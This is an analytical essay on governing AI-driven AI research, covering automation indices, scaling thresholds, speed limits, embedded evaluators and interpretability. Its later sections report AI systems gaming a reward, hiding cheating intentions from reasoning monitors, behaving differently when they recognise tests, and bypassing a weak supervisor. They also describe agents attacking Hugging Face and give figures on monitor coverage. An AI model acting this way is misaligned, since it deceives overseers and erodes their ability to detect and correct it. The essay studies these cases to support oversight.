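David Collingridge described a more general version of this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI-driven research to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on subjects from new weapons to the rights of digital minds. They argue for preparing now, because people can't leave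 all these decisions to later AI systems.

A government can prepare without deciding today whether to slow the loop. For example, a legislature could give a regulator the power to halt dangerous training runs, and the regulator could hire the staff it would need to use that power. In an emergency, the regulator could then act much sooner than if the legislature still had to draft a law. A small group might be able to abuse this power, so the legislature could require a court's approval for each use and set an expiry date for the law.

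## Keeping AI development open to human analysis

A regulator that can halt a training run still has to know when to do so. Most of the evidence is inside a few companies, and even their engineers see less of the research as AI systems do more of it. Governments and companies can try to keep AI development visible by measuring it, slowing it down or making the models easier to interpret.

### Measuring how much AI systems do

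A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before the event people want to anticipate. Test scores are poor leading indicators of a self-improvement loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks show what AI systems can do but cannot show how much those systems speed up AI development.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure AI's part in the research directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from AL0 to AL5, which Epoch AI had developed. The most important levels are:

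- AL0: AI is not involved.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person.

In February 2026, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. By August, 26% was at AL4, and over 90% was at AL3 or AL4. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

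The index's main weakness is that Anthropic's own models made these ratings. A model might give AI systems too much credit, for instance because an agent records every step it takes, while the engineer who had the idea wrote one line about it in Slack. If the same model rated both months, a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so it could not explain the rise. But the bias could have grown if agents kept more detailed records in August than in February.

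People could check this by rating a random sample of the work themselves. With 200 records, an estimate of 26% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to expose a serious mistake. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method that would let other companies publish comparable figures.

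Epoch AI has suggested a shared list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. Such a list could separate "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next". This distinction would make the index much more informative, because deciding on experiments may be a very small share of the recorded work and still determine the direction of the research.

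In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed further indicators, such as how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital, and how often AI systems subvert the people in charge of them. They also want to know whether safety research and human oversight are keeping up.

Anthropic reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked each action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand. People looked at about 50 of the flagged records, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records. These 50 may have been the right ones to read, but that depends almost entirely on the automated monitors.

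Companies disclose nearly all this evidence voluntarily, and CSET describes their disclosures as patchy. The disclosures can also be misleading. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report for August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

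### Thresholds and the gaps between measurements

Some companies promise what they will do when a measurement reaches a certain level. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. As Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* summarises the idea, the company tests each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and withholds any model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards.

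A threshold commitment suits people with partial foresight, because it does not require anyone to predict when a model will reach the threshold. It also makes the company decide how to respond before it has a finished product to sell. But the company must notice in time that a model has reached the threshold, and a fast development loop can take models from safely below it to far above it between two measurements.

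Suppose that safeguards become necessary at a capability of 100, that capability doubles every d months, that the company measures it every m months, and that the safeguards take s months to build. To be ready in time, the company has to start building them as soon as a measurement exceeds

100 / 2^((m + s)/d)

With measurements every six months and safeguards that take three months to build, the results are:

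| Doubling time | Growth between measurements | Level at which to start building |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 21 |
| 2 months | 8 times | 4.4 |
| 1 month | 64 times | 0.2 |

In the last row, the company would have to start when its models had one five-hundredth of the dangerous capability, and the danger would probably seem far-fetched then. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but in an accelerating loop the doubling time would shrink after the last measurement.

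A company can reduce the problem by measuring after a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed time. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, as well as every three months. Anthropic also promised to define early "warning sign evaluations" for the next level of risk before training models at the current one. According to Obsolete, the policy in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had thresholds for the next level but no longer contained these detailed early tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Companies may have good reasons to revise a policy, but a promise is of little use to a regulator if the company can change it as the threshold approaches.

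Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in November 2026 that the company appeared to have already crossed it, according to thezvi. METR had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

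Some of the acceleration showed up only in unreleased models, so nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed it in time. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would be too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached it. A safer rule would require a company to act once it can no longer rule out having crossed a threshold, though the company would sometimes act too early.

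### Speed limits and embedded evaluators

If people cannot measure the loop often enough, they can try to slow it down. Chan and colleagues, whose growth model suggests that research could accelerate tenfold, published a set of proposals with the model in September 2026. Their paper comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. To give governments a view of the process, they recommend placing auditors inside the leading companies and making those companies report:

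- how much of their research AI systems do
- how fast their models are improving
- how they divide their research budgets
- whether they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions, and how.

They also suggest limiting how fast capabilities may grow and setting safety requirements that companies must meet before continuing. AI systems would do their research on isolated networks, and people would monitor the riskiest experiments and be able to shut them down.

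Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up their own development considerably and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

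Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two to do so would greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with access similar to employees', coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

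Anthropic took the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In October, six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they contain. The evaluators cannot see the models' architecture. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the original promise excellent but thought the companies had not fully kept it, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

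A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. This is a good argument for hiring more evaluators. Even six people may learn something that outsiders otherwise wouldn't, but the public shouldn't take their silence about the rest of the company as reassurance.

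*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, minimum safety standards and a speed limit on self-improvement. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period and said it might extend this later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

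A waiting period sets a minimum time for each round of improvement. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait only four. Capability could then not become infinite in a finite time, by Ord's argument about minimum generation times. The rule has a larger effect when the loop is faster. If developing a successor takes three months, a 14-day wait adds about 15% to the length of each generation, but if it takes a week, the same wait triples it.

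However, the wait does not limit how much each generation improves, and the previous model can continue doing research in the meantime. Anthropic also exempts safety work. Evaluators can easily check when a model started work, but they will find it harder to judge whether an experiment is safety research, because a method that makes models follow instructions better may also make them more capable.

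Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Governments have done less. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Two weeks later, six companies signed a White House agreement that includes independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement limits the pace of development.

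### Competition, verification and forgone benefits

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Anthropic made this argument in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei put the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than a year.

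If a company has a six-month lead over a competitor that develops successors equally fast but never waits, a 90-day wait per generation uses up the lead in two generations, while a 14-day wait uses it up in about 13. This may be why Anthropic recommends a long wait for everybody but observes a short one when acting alone. People therefore have less time to study each model when the wait is voluntary.

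The competitors have not stopped. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November. Anthropic has since paused general releases, but a company can pause releases without pausing research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, expected research to continue while companies held back what they had developed. AI systems could then help develop their successors as fast as before, while outsiders would see less of the process.

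Competition between governments is harder to restrain. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese state newspaper claiming that pacing was an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while asking for its cooperation, so the newspaper's claim is easy to believe in Beijing.

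Any agreement would need verification. In June Anthropic cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. It also accepted that companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. AI development is harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a successor model or answering customers' questions, and companies may be able to improve their software without constructing new buildings. Anthropic's redactions show that inspection is awkward even when the company has invited the inspectors. Chan and colleagues sensibly recommend developing ways to verify an agreement before anyone needs one.

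Critics also disagree about who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the industry should not police itself, and that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, worried about giving officials a kill switch and about rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow. Both dangers are real, but neither objection shows that a waiting period wouldn't work. Others think it wouldn't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that people must not build AI they cannot control, however slowly they do it.

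Delay can also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI research led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a 90-day delay would mean about 25,000 more deaths. But a delay in AI development need not delay medicine by the same amount, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials take time however capable the model is. A waiting period limited to AI research would also let a company give the new model to biologists immediately, unlike a general pause in releases or training.

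### Interpretability and readable reasoning

Extra time helps only if people can learn something from the model they are studying. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, such as by finding patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

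Interpretability can also reveal when a safety test is misleading. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model told evaluators it suspected a test, or refused to continue, about 13% of the time. Anthropic's researchers also found that the network's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. The researchers could not have measured this effect from the model's answers alone. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its good results did not depend entirely on recognising tests.

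Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it. Suppose that model A, while redesigning the training of model B, writes "the reward signal gives long answers higher scores, so I can raise the score by making B wordy". An engineer who reads this can stop the change before the training run. Without the written reasoning, she might not discover the problem until B is finished.

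In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps to detect cheating. They used one model to monitor another, an agent working on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 60% when it could see just the actions. They then penalised the agent during training for reasoning about cheating. It learned to stop mentioning its intentions, and often continued to cheat. Developers who want reasoning to stay informative therefore have to avoid training it to look good.

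Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such training. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it said so in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, and fewer tasks are that hard for a more capable model.

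In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, so people could rely on it less to detect misbehaviour. A self-improvement loop could make this worse even if the system isn't trying to hide anything. Written reasoning costs money, and a system told to cut costs has a reason to shorten it or replace it with something only machines can read. When agents in the simulated market had to pay for tokens, they came to write much less, although nobody had asked them to be obscure. If people want successors to stay readable, they have to make readability a requirement and be prepared to reject a cheaper or more capable model that doesn't meet it.

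### Forecasting and safety research by AI systems

Human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, so people will be tempted to ask AI systems what other AI systems will do.

AI systems have become fairly good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuous test in which models and people predict events whose outcomes are still unknown. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 after an adjustment for question difficulty, and the best model scored 0.101. The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

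An AI forecaster can be useful without explaining its reasoning, because people can score its predictions. But they can score only predictions whose outcomes are known, and most of those look just weeks or months ahead. A good score on elections and share prices is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict what its own fifth successor will be like. Earlier forecasts of human-led research are weak evidence about an automated research loop for much the same reason.

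AI systems can also do safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which resembles the problem people face when they supervise machines more capable than themselves. In a week, human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the two models' performance, while the copies of Claude closed 97% after about 800 hours of combined work.

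This is an impressive result on a problem with a clear score, but the best method did not significantly improve a production model when the researchers tried it. Some of the AI researchers also looked for ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which bypassed the weak model. People caught this because they understood the task, but they may not understand the tasks for which they most need help.

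Using one AI model to assess another leads to a regress. People who cannot judge whether model C is safe might ask model B, but then they have to know whether B is reliable, and B is the kind of system whose behaviour they were trying to foresee. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor warns that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or tamper with the training of their successors. Even if B is honest, it may have the same blind spot as C, especially if B helped to design C.

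Using an AI assistant to check another AI need not lead to an endless regress. People can start with a weaker model they have tested thoroughly and use it to watch a stronger one, as Baker and colleagues did. They can also ask the assistant for something they can check, such as the line of code that contains a flaw, instead of a verdict they have to trust. If the assistant finds no problem, neither method shows that there is none.

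People can also use several assistants as monitors. If two monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share, both miss a little over 5%, so the second monitor helps much less. Models from different companies may share fewer weaknesses, although they are trained on much of the same text. People can estimate the overlap by planting faults and counting how often both monitors miss them, as long as the planted faults resemble those a capable system would introduce.

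### What people can leave to later systems

If people could find an AI system they had good reason to trust, they might leave many hard problems to it. A much more capable adviser might settle in a day what a human committee could not settle in ten years, so effort spent on the problem now could be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems but reject the view that solving alignment would take care of everything else. They identify three kinds of work that cannot wait:

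- Some problems arrive before the trustworthy adviser does. AI systems may help people make new weapons, or help a small group seize power, well before any system is capable and reliable enough to advise on the response.
- Some opportunities close early. For example, companies and countries may agree to share power or resources while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the eventual leader has much less reason to agree once it is in front.
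- Some work affects when people get advice from capable AI systems and whether they use it. An adviser is no help to a government that has no access to it, or that cannot tell good advice from bad.

A question can safely wait if a late answer would be as good as an early one. Nobody can reach distant galaxies yet, so the detailed rules for dividing them up could be left until later, provided that somebody first prevents the leader in a race for space resources from claiming everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse include such races among the challenges of an intelligence explosion.

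It is urgent to measure how AI systems help shape their own development, test their successors and keep the successors' reasoning readable. People need this work to decide whether an AI adviser deserves their trust, so they cannot leave it to the adviser.
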